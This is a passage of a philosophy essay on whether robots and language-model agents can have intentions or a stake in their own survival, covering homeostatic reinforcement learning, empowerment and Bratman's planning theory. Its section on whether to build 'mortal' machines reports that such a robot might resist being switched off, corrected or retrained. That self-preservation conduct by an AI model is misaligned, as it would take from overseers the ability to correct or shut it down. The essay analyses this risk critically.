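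Yoshida and colleagues adapted their test for ownership from the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own. They showed GPT-4 pictures of a knife pointing at Alter3's hand, as if from the android's point of view, and asked what it would do. With the hand at a natural angle, GPT-4's response was to pull the hand back in all five trials, and Alter3 did so. When they turned the picture by 90 degrees, the response was to release or pick up the knife. When they replaced the knife with a harmless mop, the android reached out as if to grasp it.

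GPT-4 could have pulled the hand away from the knife without concern for a body of its own, since anyone who has read many stories about knives could predict that response. In one trial it wrote of "surprise and fear", but the prompt had asked it to include emotional expressions and told it that it could move the arm in the picture. The knife was also in a picture, and Alter3 has no sense of touch that would register a cut. GPT-4 usually described the hand as a mannequin's or a prosthesis.

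Yoshida and colleagues call the avoidance "likely a programmed response" and conclude that Alter3 has not fully met the criteria for a minimal self. They think touch and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, might help. Those senses would give the controller more information about the body, but whether the body's condition mattered to it would remain an open question.

Newer androids have more capable bodies. Brothers Judd Blog's *SPEAKING AS A wasp…* (2026) quotes an Interesting Engineering report on a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech that can move in 88 independent ways, about twice as many as Alter3. The humanoid runs on a language model that, according to the company, recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a robot-brain company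 predicts that humanoids will complete most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027. Even if accurate, these claims about what the machines can do and recognise don't show that anything is at stake for the machines themselves.

### Four grades of body

"Embodied" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about robots comes from switching between these meanings. It can mean having a body that moves as a controller directs, or having a body that can be damaged. It can also mean having a controller that monitors the body's condition and acts to keep it within limits, as some machines do. Or it can mean having a living body, which continually produces itself.

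| System | Moves? | Can be damaged? | Monitors and regulates its condition? | Continually produces itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server agent | No | Only the computers it runs on | No | No |
| Alter3 with GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Charging android | Yes | Yes | Yes, its battery | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The server agent depends on computers that somebody has to power and cool, but it takes no part in this. Alter3's software can read the positions of the robot's joints, but that isn't the same as monitoring damage. A punctured air line could disable an arm without GPT-4 receiving any sign of a problem.

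The charging android goes further, since it responds to a condition on which its own operation depends. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, put language models in a similar position. The models controlled a wheeled robot and had to deliver butter in an office. They could drive, turn and take photographs, and could also check the battery and dock with a charger. According to Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task*, the best models scored 40% on the full task, and people scored 95%.

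In one run the battery was low and the robot could not dock. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model controlling the robot, filled its log with lines such as "INITIATE ROBOT EXORCISM PROTOCOL!" The model seems to have continued a familiar story about a machine breaking down, since another line, "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", comes from the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed out LLM powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* suggests instead that the model must have seen the situation as an existential crisis, but a flat battery would have stopped the robot without changing the model's weights. Other models reacted differently to the same low battery, which also suggests that the reaction had more to do with the model than with the danger to the robot.

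Even a machine that really regulates its body need not do so for its own sake. The News International's *China launches world’s first biomimetic AI robot that feels human* describes Moya, an android from the Shanghai company Droidup that keeps its body between 32°C and 36°C. Moya stays warm so that people will find it pleasant to touch, whereas a human body has to keep its temperature within narrow limits to stay alive.

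Charging a battery is a better case, because the android can't work without power, but on Jonas's account it loses nothing when the battery runs out. If he and the enactivists are right, only a body that continually produces itself gives its owner the bodily stake that the survival thesis requires. Engineers have tried to make machines more like such bodies with homeostatic designs, in which a machine acts to keep its internal conditions within viability limits.

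Embodiment and a stake in one's body are therefore different, and each can occur without much of the other. Alter3 has expressive limbs and a face but no stake in keeping them. A tree barely moves, but its own activity maintains it, and it dies if that activity stops. Adding arms and cameras to a language model may well make it better at acting in the world, as Miller expects, without bringing it any closer to self-concern. The four grades also do not measure care in Heidegger's sense. A machine with a way of life to lose might have a stake that none of them captures.

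### Robots that seem vulnerable

People respond to a robot's appearance and behavior, whatever its degree of embodiment. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports a promise that such a robot "will love you unconditionally". The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, with Durt and Froese, warns against ascribing understanding or consciousness to a system just because its text resembles ours. This warning applies even more strongly to a machine that also has a face and a warm hand.

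Barandiaran and Almendros explain part of the attraction by comparing a chatbot conversation to an imaginary one with an absent friend. In the imaginary conversation, a person supplies both sides. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, but the person still supplies some of what makes them a partner's replies. On this view, the experience of conversation is real, although there is no agent on the other side.

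Other philosophers in the phenomenological tradition argue that a controllable, unbreakable machine is good enough as an instrument, but that people could live with a robot as an equal only if it had a fragile body like their own. They draw on Merleau-Ponty's idea that people understand one another through the similarity of their bodies, and on Emmanuel Levinas's view that meeting someone vulnerable calls a person to ethical responsibility. Their example is Toyohashi University's Sociable Trash Robot, which can't pick up rubbish by itself. People who see it struggling help it, and may come to care about litter they had ignored.

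The example shows that a robot's apparent need can change how people act, but the robot needs help only with a job its designers chose. A robot with a truly fragile body would have more to lose only in the sense that it could break, as a vase can. Making robots seem more vulnerable would also make Fuchs's warning harder to heed, because people would feel they should help the robots whether or not the robots had anything at stake.

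## Machines built to keep themselves going

The android Moya's warm skin and the trash robot's helplessness serve the people around them. Some researchers want to build a machine with needs of its own. It would have a body it could lose and a controller that works to preserve that body. If they succeed, the survival thesis would set one requirement for machine intention rather than rule it out.

### Bodies that can be damaged

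The best-known proposal is *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. In their view, an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as living things do. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates the complaint with a program that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one.

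Man and Damasio's machine would have a soft body, because soft materials can carry sensors for pressure, stretch and temperature, and because a soft body is vulnerable somewhat as flesh is. The machine would also sense its internal state, such as its remaining energy, and act to keep that state within limits. A blow, a hot surface and a missed charge would then all count for the machine as threats to its ability to keep going.

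Man and Damasio hold that true agency arises when a machine acts with a preference for existing over dissolving. They also describe this as the machine reliably predicting its own existence. The two descriptions differ, because a forecaster can reliably predict rain without preferring it. Step 3 of the argument requires the preference, which is much harder to test for than the prediction.

They are more cautious about felt concern. They think soft matter alone is not enough to produce feeling, and they allow that the wet chemistry of living tissue may be essential.

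### Reward as a fall in need

A way to make a machine act on its internal state already exists. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn it a reward, which is just a number. Usually a programmer decides what earns the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate it from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, its ideal value. The drive is the distance between the present state and the set point, and the reward is the fall in drive:

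reward = drive before − drive after

Their definition allows several measures of distance. Suppose a robot regulates only its battery, with a set point of 100, and uses the squared distance:

drive = (100 − charge)²

Charging from 40 to 60 lowers the drive from 3,600 to 1,600, which gives a reward of 2,000. Charging from 80 to 100 lowers it from 400 to 0, which gives a reward of 400. The same amount of charge is five times as rewarding to the emptier robot, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

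Simply adding up these rewards gives the robot no reason to avoid nearly running flat. Suppose the robot, at 40, can either charge to 100 now or first do a job that runs its battery down to 5 and then charge to 100. Charging now earns 3,600. Doing the job first loses 5,425 on the way down and earns 9,025 on the way up, which also comes to 3,600. Keramati and Gutkin show that, to prevent this, the agent has to discount later rewards. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, doing the job first is worth about 2,700, so the robot charges now. They prove more generally that an agent that maximizes its total discounted reward also minimizes its total discounted deviation from its set point.

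An agent of this kind can also act on a need it doesn't have yet. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same. This is more than a simple thermostat can do, but it is still a learned response to a signal. Nothing in the model lets an agent settle on a plan, as the woman visiting her brother did.

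The formula doesn't require the agent to depend on what it regulates, either. A programmer could replace the battery's charge with the number of marbles in a jar, and the robot would collect marbles, giving this higher priority when the jar was nearly empty. Even when the formula uses the battery's charge, it represents a charge of 0 only as a larger distance from the set point. To give the robot a stake in what it regulates, its designers would have to connect that number to the robot's ability to keep operating.

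### What researchers have built

The neuroscientist Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe made a simple version of that connection in the Cyber Rodents, 22 cm long robots that run on battery packs. Each has two wheels, a wide-angle camera and a magnetic jaw for gripping packs. In one experiment, a robot received a reward whenever it grabbed a pack and recharged. It wandered at random at first, but by associating the reward with what it had just sensed and done, it learned to drive straight to the nearest pack. Doya and Uchibe also found that the robots kept to routine ways of foraging when their charge was high and tried new ones when it was low.

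The rodents also had software "genes" that set features of their learning, such as how widely they explored. In simulation, the researchers scored the robots by how many packs they caught, copied the genes of the best with random changes, and repeated this over many generations. The resulting settings helped the real robots learn too.

The Cyber Rodents need batteries to run, but they learn from a reward that the researchers assigned to catching one. A rodent isn't destroyed when its battery runs out, and in these experiments the researchers' score decided which genes survived. Doya thinks robots can need something like emotion only when they learn with a great deal of autonomy and their performance affects whether they stay switched on.

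A later study by Stefan Elfwing in Doya's unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) let mating behaviour evolve in simulated Cyber Rodents. OIST's *Look Who’s Evolving Now* describes 70 experiments of 1,000 generations each. When a robot could see both a battery and the back of a possible mate, Foragers went for the battery, while Trackers waited for the other robot to turn round so that they could mate. In some experiments both types survived, in a stable mixture of 25% Foragers and 75% Trackers. Selection therefore need not favour robots that put their own upkeep ahead of a chance to mate, even when they need batteries to keep running.

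Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, wanted a system whose own mistakes could harm it. They used a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and let the digits alter its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. At regular intervals the network can "ingest" the digit it has just read or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the rate by a tenth of its starting value, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it by the same amount. To choose, the network tests one copy of itself with the new rate and another with the old rate on images it has recently seen, and ingests the digit if the new rate gives more accurate answers.

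The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0 might be labeled 9 and every 9 labeled 0. At the highest setting, they made 500 swaps in each pass through the training images, or one for every 100 images. An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. With no swaps, the self-regulating network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. Man and colleagues used only two sets of images and did not compare their network with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate.

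This is good evidence that a network can benefit from controlling its own learning rate when the world changes quickly, but weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. In the published algorithm, the effect on the learning rate depends on the label the network gives an image, not on the correct one. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, it gets the effect of an 8, so its mistakes have no unexpected effects. The network also evaluates each change by whether it helps classify digits, which is the researchers' task. Its self-regulation therefore serves the task, whereas according to the survival thesis, a task could matter to the network only because its own existence did.

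Another experiment separates sensing a body's needs from acting on them. Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, put a simulated agent on a 15-by-15 grid with no external reward. The agent saw its surroundings more clearly towards the right of the grid, and a number representing its bodily health tended to rise towards the top. The agent received only a rough reading of this number. Part of its network learned to predict how each move would change the number, and an extra link, which Pae calls conation, trained the agent to favour moves with good predicted effects.

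Pae trained 30 agents with this link and 30 without it. Both groups learned to predict the effects of their moves well. Agents with the link typically spent 69.0% of their time in the top right ninth of the grid, where conditions were best, compared with 38.4% for those without it. A system can therefore represent what is good for its body without that having much effect on its behavior.

Pae's agents also had a slowly changing internal state, called a perspective, that shaped how they processed what they sensed. When Pae lowered the bodily number for 20 steps, the perspective still carried a trace of the disturbance after it ended, so the agent processed identical inputs differently. The trace was almost absent in a third group, in which Pae had cut the route from the body to the perspective.

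Pae doesn't claim that the agent is conscious. Having a stake seems to require both registering one's condition and being moved by it, and Pae's experiment is useful because it shows that the two can be separated. But Pae had to build in the link between them, and the agent has no body to lose. Although it tends to raise its bodily reading, a low reading doesn't impair its senses or movements in Pae's equations.

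### Death as the end of options

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio and Rousse, set out what such a machine would need to be mortal. They borrow the phrases "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death" from Heidegger, but use them to name conditions an engineer could build in, rather than his concept of care.

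They use "being-in-the-world" to mean that the agent is part of its environment, so that events there can change its sensors, its limbs and even the way it chooses actions. In most simulations, much of the agent is out of reach of the simulated world. For example, when a character in a game falls off a cliff, the fall does not damage the program that controls it. Some cases are intermediate, such as a simulated agent that has to find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp.

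Being-towards-death means the agent will drift into a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. In a terminal state, nothing the agent does makes any difference, and there is no restart. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of irreversibility, which they measure by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid.

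They connect death with behaviour through empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it next. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, give the formula, here in simplified notation:

E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

A is the agent's action and S is what it senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways to assign probabilities to the agent's possible actions.

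Suppose the warehouse android is at a crossing and can enter any of four aisles, each of which it can recognise. The uncertainty about what it will see is greatest, at log₂ 4 = 2 bits, when it is equally likely to choose each aisle. Once its choice is known, no uncertainty remains, so its empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If its legs lock, every command has the same outcome, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Its empowerment is also 0 if it can walk but its camera has failed and it can't tell the aisles apart, because only differences that the agent can detect count.

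Every terminal state therefore has zero empowerment, but zero empowerment does not always mean death. A patient under general anaesthetic can't influence anything for an hour, yet his body keeps itself alive throughout. Conversely, the android could keep all its options open for years without doing anything to maintain itself, if technicians replaced its parts. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that keeping empowerment above zero amounts to self-maintenance, since an agent does this by preserving its own ability to keep empowerment above zero. But technicians could preserve that ability for the android, so keeping empowerment above zero need not be self-maintenance. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that seeking empowerment doesn't itself make an agent's existence precarious.

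Christov-Moore and colleagues define terminal states from the agent's point of view, so a state can be terminal even if someone else could restore the agent. By that standard, if the android can't recharge itself, it dies when its battery runs out, whereas on Jonas's account it loses nothing.

They also define "intention" as the output of an agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. Even a thermostat has intentions in that sense. Their framework may show what it takes to be mortal, but it doesn't show that a mortal machine could be settled on doing something.

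### From self-care to care for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that mortal machines would come to care about others as well as themselves, and suggest two ways this might happen. An agent that plans far ahead may find that it has more options when the agents around it are doing well, because they can pool resources and share information. It may also come to treat others who reliably coordinate with it as part of itself, and extend its self-concern to them. If an agent is part of its environment and doesn't fully control even its own body, the boundary between the agent and its environment isn't fixed.

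The experiment they consider most relevant gives this only partial support. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy could be high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and the run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. Only one of the agents could reach food, and at each step it had to eat or pass food to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared, and letting it see its partner's energy made no real difference. It learned to share when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own:

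drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

With the battery formula, a fully charged robot whose partner is at 40 has a drive of 1,800. If it charges its partner to 60, its drive falls to 800, so it earns a reward of 1,000 for helping.

In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food across a row of five squares and work out its partner's energy from an outward "expression". The pair survived for an average of 356 steps when the agent could see the expression but its drive did not include its partner's. They survived for 2,147 steps with the combined drive alone, and for up to 2,812 when the agent could also see the expression.

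Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support because care appeared once the agent's drive extended to its partner. But Yoshida and Man wrote that extension into the formula; it didn't arise from self-care. Still, the experiment is not a decisive test of the first way, because the agent earned its reward for reducing its drive, not for lasting longer. It therefore had no incentive to prevent its partner's death, which would end the run. An agent that valued its future options might have learned to keep its partner alive.

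Even if it had, its reason for helping would be a poor basis for trust. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care of the elderly as a use for such machines. But a patient with advanced dementia can do little to widen a robot's options and may behave unpredictably, so the robot would have little reason of either kind to care about her, even though she is among the people who most need its help.

A combined drive avoids this problem because the patient's need counts whether or not she is useful. But a robot that responds to signs of distress could lower its drive by no longer noticing the distress instead of relieving it. The simulated agent could not look away from its partner, though a real robot might be able to. In either case, the combined drive produces the helping, and it is not clear that the robot's own mortality adds anything.

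### Who chose the set point?

The main objection to all these designs is that when a designer chooses the set point, the purpose is the designer's rather than the machine's. The android keeps its battery charged because engineers wanted a robot that could work without help. Sims argues that tasks assigned by designers have no relevance for the agent itself. Guckelsberger and Salge raise the same worry, which they take from Froese and Ziemke.

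The usual reply is that we didn't choose our set points either. Evolution gave us a body temperature of about 37°C and a liking for sugar, yet we still regard a feverish person's discomfort as their own. If a purpose that came from outside couldn't be one's own, people would have no purposes of their own.

Researchers can also let rewards evolve in simulation. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated agents that inherited from their parents, with random changes, how rewarding they found food and movement. Agents with little energy were more likely to die, and those with plenty were more likely to have offspring, without anyone selecting the best ones. Starting from random values, the agents evolved to find food rewarding. Some evolved a slight dislike of movement, which saves energy, while others evolved to find movement strongly rewarding, although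 this could make them waste energy.

Kanagawa and Doya still decided how much energy food contains and how quickly agents starve. Sims raises a similar point against evolutionary simulations in general, since designers choose their settings. But if the objection is only that an agent didn't choose the conditions under which its goals arose, it also applies to bacteria, which didn't choose the laws of chemistry and still have purposes of their own.

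A defender of the objection might answer that evolution has no use for us, whereas designers build robots to be useful. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent*, for instance, suggests that work on the Cyber Rodents could lead to swarms of robots that gather surveillance data and repair equipment. But Jonas's pilot had purposes of his own even though he was useful to his commander, and a creature's needs can likewise be its own even when they are useful to someone else. Breeders have selected meat chickens for large appetites because birds that eat more grow faster, but the hunger is still the chicken's own.

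A better version of the objection concerns how the set point relates to the body. A technician can change the android's set point from 100 to 30 by editing a number, and the android will let its charge fall to 30 without harm. If a doctor could raise the temperature that a patient's body maintains from 37°C to 45°C, the patient would die. The body's set point can therefore be wrong for the body itself, regardless of who or what fixed it, while the android's can be wrong only for the people who need its work.

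This is a good reason to deny that the android has a bodily stake, but not to think that no machine could have one. A badly chosen set point could destroy a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself.

The comparison also does not show which purposes are a system's own. It identifies bodily needs, but as with the pilot's love for his children, we need a further argument to show that a purpose of one's own depends on having such needs.

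### Whether to build them

Christov-Moore and colleagues want researchers to develop mortal machines, partly for safety. They argue that an agent that has learned that some losses are permanent will be cautious about drastic actions. They also think people would find its motives easier to understand, because people are mortal too.

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, make a related case for language models that also process images and video. They propose giving these models lasting internal states to regulate and testing how well they regulate them. They note that nobody had yet given such models internal states in the biological sense. They also suggest that safety could emerge if people and models were sensitive to each other's needs.

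The opposing proposal is a social agreement not to give AI a vulnerable body or a drive to preserve itself. Its supporters point out that most international principles treat AI as a tool for human use. A machine with a stake in its own survival would no longer be only a tool, and people might have to consider whether it had rights.

Such a machine might also resist being switched off. Guckelsberger and Salge observe that deactivating a robot reduces its empowerment to zero, so a robot built to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. The resistance would come from a drive its designers built in, not from self-protection as a means to some other goal. This risk remains despite the argument about caution, because an agent that dreads permanent losses of its own may take drastic action to avoid one.

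Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share our priorities. They offer no direct evidence for either claim. Man and colleagues propose giving selfish machines more feelings so that they can understand others' self-interest.

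Yoshida and Man's results give some support to the idea that having needs helps an agent understand the needs of others. Their agent learned to read its partner's expressions by learning how its own expressions varied with its energy. When the agent could see its partner's expression and had the combined drive, the pair survived for at least 2,625 steps on average with this training and fewer than 1,200 without it. But the method worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, and a robot with a battery has much less in common with an elderly patient.

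Understanding a need is also different from being moved by it, and the agent shared because of the added drive. The formula would let a designer give the partner's drive full weight and the agent's own drive none. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would have to protect itself to help. Designers therefore have little reason so far to build in self-preservation if they want caring behaviour. They do have a reason if they want machines with genuine intentions and accept the survival thesis, but they would then have to build machines that could lose something by being switched off.

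## Intention as planning and commitment, without care

If intention depended only on how a system plans and acts, a machine could have intentions without having anything to lose. Bratman's planning theory is the best-developed account of this kind. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go.

### Bratman's four roles

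People rarely have time to think everything through when they act, and they have to coordinate with others and with their later selves. Plans help with both. If a woman decided in January to visit her brother in June but reconsidered every morning, she would have less time for other things, and her neighbour couldn't arrange to feed her cat while she was away.

On Bratman's account, her intention plays four roles. It settles what she will do, so although she may still want to go walking that week, she has stopped choosing between the two. It resists reconsideration, so an advertisement for cheap flights to Rome doesn't make her think again, though news that her brother will be away might. It requires her to work out the means, such as how to get there and who will look after the cat. It also rules out incompatible options, so she can turn down an invitation for the same week without asking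 which she would enjoy more.

Bratman also distinguishes what people intend from what they merely expect, and the roles help to tell the two apart. The woman expects to arrive tired, but she takes no steps to make herself tired, and no part of her plan would fail if she arrived fresh.

The roles are partly standards that an agent can fail to meet. Someone who plans to be in two places at the same time has made a mistake, but she may well intend both until she notices. So a machine doesn't have to meet the standards perfectly to have intentions, as long as it tends to correct its lapses.

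Bratman's account does not mention bodies or survival. This omission is weaker evidence against the survival thesis than it may seem. Bratman was asking what plans add for people, who already want things, so he did not need to explain what it takes to want something.

### Commitment and prediction

The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned much of Bratman's theory into logic in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). They say an agent has a persistent goal if it has chosen an outcome, believes the outcome has not come about yet, and will keep the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to do the action believing, just beforehand, that it is about to do it, which excludes doing it by accident.

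Cohen and Levesque tested their ideas on an imaginary household robot called Willie, whose owner asks for a beer. The first Willie agrees and then does something else. A second brings the beer even though the owner has said "never mind". A third smashes the last bottle, which makes the goal impossible and so allows the robot to abandon it. Cohen and Levesque deal with the second Willie by letting an intention depend on a further condition, such as the owner's still wanting the beer. Their logic excludes the third because a robot can't choose both a future in which it delivers the bottle and one in which it smashes it.

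The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains his view by comparing three ways to predict what a system will do. We can work from its physics, work from its design, or take what Dennett called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means assuming that the system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs, senses and history, and that it will act rationally on them. For example, a dehydrated animal that sees a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it believes a predator is waiting there. On Dennett's view, a system really has those beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and no other practicable strategy does as well.

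This is a low standard, since Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as a very simple case. A stricter test in the same spirit is whether ascribing a settled plan lets us predict more than ascribing desires alone. The woman's case meets this test, because anyone who knows that she has decided on June can predict that she will refuse an invitation she would otherwise have accepted.

### Companies as a test case

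Companies fit Bratman's description well, although they have no metabolism. Suppose a bakery company decides to open a branch in Leeds. The board stops comparing cities, the property manager looks for premises, and the finance director turns down a purchase that would use up the money for the branch. A small rise in the price of flour would not be enough to make the board reconsider.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) discusses a kind of case in which the company's intention is more than shorthand for the directors' intentions. Suppose three directors agree that the company should open the branch only if there is enough demand and the rent is affordable.

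| | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Open the branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote separately on rent and demand and then act on the results, it will open the branch even though most of its directors think it shouldn't.

A defender of the survival thesis can reply that companies consist of living people, and that the plan would be pointless unless something mattered to them. This is true, but it changes the thesis, which requires the agent's own bodily existence to be at stake. If it is enough for people involved in the plan to care, the server agent may qualify too, because the shop's owner cares whether the shop is open. The defender could answer that the directors are part of the company, unlike the owner, who is not part of the server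 agent.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on Dennett's later work, also emphasises parts but uses a different criterion. A typical corporation goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's goals change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. According to the talk, only goals that come from the parts in this way belong to a mind that really cares. By that standard, the bakery company doesn't care about the branch, even if everyone who works there does.

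The defender can also deny that companies intend anything. This fits step 4, which doesn't count bankruptcy as a stake, but it means rejecting an ordinary and useful way of explaining what companies do. The case shows that a system can play all of Bratman's roles without a body of its own, and that people readily say such a system has intentions, but it doesn't refute the survival thesis.

### The server agent's night

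The server agent also has to settle a question. Suppose the logs leave it with two options, undoing the evening's update or keeping it and giving the server more memory. The agent chooses to undo the update, writes the choice in its notes and starts work. This settles the question only if the choice controls what the agent does next. An engineer could test the note's role by changing it to the other option in a copy of the agent. If the copy then added memory, the note helped determine what the agent did. If the copy still undid the update, the note was only a commentary, though the decision might be stored elsewhere in the system.

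Resistance to reconsideration is harder to establish. The language model computes each step from the record so far, so a new log entry or a differently worded message from the staff could make it switch to the other option. If a harmless warning about disk space arrived halfway through, a committed agent would note it and carry on, while a distractible one would start clearing the disk. Agents that finish a day's worth of software work must carry on most of the time, but we can't infer from this how much disturbance their plans can withstand. Relying on notes doesn't count against the agent, since people rely on diaries.

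The agent deals with problems about means. To undo the update, it needs a copy of the older version, permission to install it and a spare machine to test it on. It looks for each of these because it has chosen to undo the update, and if the spare machine is out of order, it looks for another.

Another test is whether the plan rules out incompatible options. Suppose the system is due to install another update at three o'clock that would overwrite the repair. An agent that intends to keep the older version running should postpone the update, however useful its new features are. This would be good evidence of a plan only if the agent would otherwise have allowed the installation, because an agent that postpones every update at night may just be following a rule.

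Bratman's distinction between intended and expected effects also applies. Undoing the update will log some customers out, and the agent may predict this. If they stay logged in, the agent does nothing to log them out, but if the older version fails to install, it tries another way. So on Bratman's account there is a good case that the agent intends to undo the update and merely expects to log customers out. The main uncertainty is how firmly the agent holds to its plan.

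### What researchers have found inside language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They confidently answer yes to the first question. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second, simpler program to predict from the model's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. They had also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and the model played equally well in those.

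This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, but keeping track of something is closer to belief than to intention. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about dispositions to act. They note that coding agents break a goal into parts, often write out a plan and follow it, and revise it when something fails. They find this hard to dismiss but do not think it settles the question.

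In his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether anything inside a language model has all the features he attributes to intentions. He explains these features in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, starting with the difference between believing that there is beer in the fridge and intending to put some there. Unlike a belief, which should fit the world, an intention should make the world fit it. Intentions can also be about the next second or the next decade, and as detailed as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job. Drawing on Bratman, Williams adds that intentions involve commitment and play a role in planning.

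One candidate is the function vector, an internal pattern that Eric Todd and colleagues found in language models. It helps a model answer "down" when given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" followed by "up". When they inserted the pattern while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". The pattern therefore helps cause a type of action, not just one particular word.

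The other candidate comes from Anthropic, whose researchers studied how its model Claude completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so Claude was not just looking for a rhyme once it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the representation, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

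Williams finds fairly strong evidence of planning here but weak evidence of commitment, which seems right. The rhyme experiment shows that the planned word shapes the line, but not that Claude would stick to that word if it found a slightly better one. The plan also covers only one line of verse, whereas the server agent works for hours, and the agent's longer plans depend partly on notes outside the model.

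Williams also questions what these representations are for. In the first phase of training, a model only predicts text that people have written, so a state that helps it predict "rabbit" may be more like a forecast than an intention. In later training, developers reward answers that the model itself produces, which can favour internal states for their effect on what the model does. A fully trained model may therefore have representations whose function is to direct its output, even if an earlier version did not.

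Iwan Williams's PhilPeople page describes his overall result as mixed. It also describes a paper he wrote with several colleagues, which argues that some generative models may have the kinds of intention that philosophers require of artists. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical of looking for beliefs and intentions inside models, and argue that the results are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. Changing the server agent's plan and watching what it does would combine internal and behavioural evidence.

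Whether a model's words mean anything is a separate issue. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a sentence like "A bat is stuck in the window" needs a speaker's intention to settle whether it is about an animal or sports equipment, and that language models have no such intentions. It argues this partly on the grounds that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to. The Othello experiment is evidence against that claim about information, and the server agent also receives information from the server itself. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meanings without any intention behind them. If this is right, "I am going to restart the server" can be meaningful and true when the agent prints it,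 even if the agent intends nothing.

### Doubts about commitment

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Shea similarly argues in *Representation and Agency* that an AI system needs some unity of purpose to be an agent.

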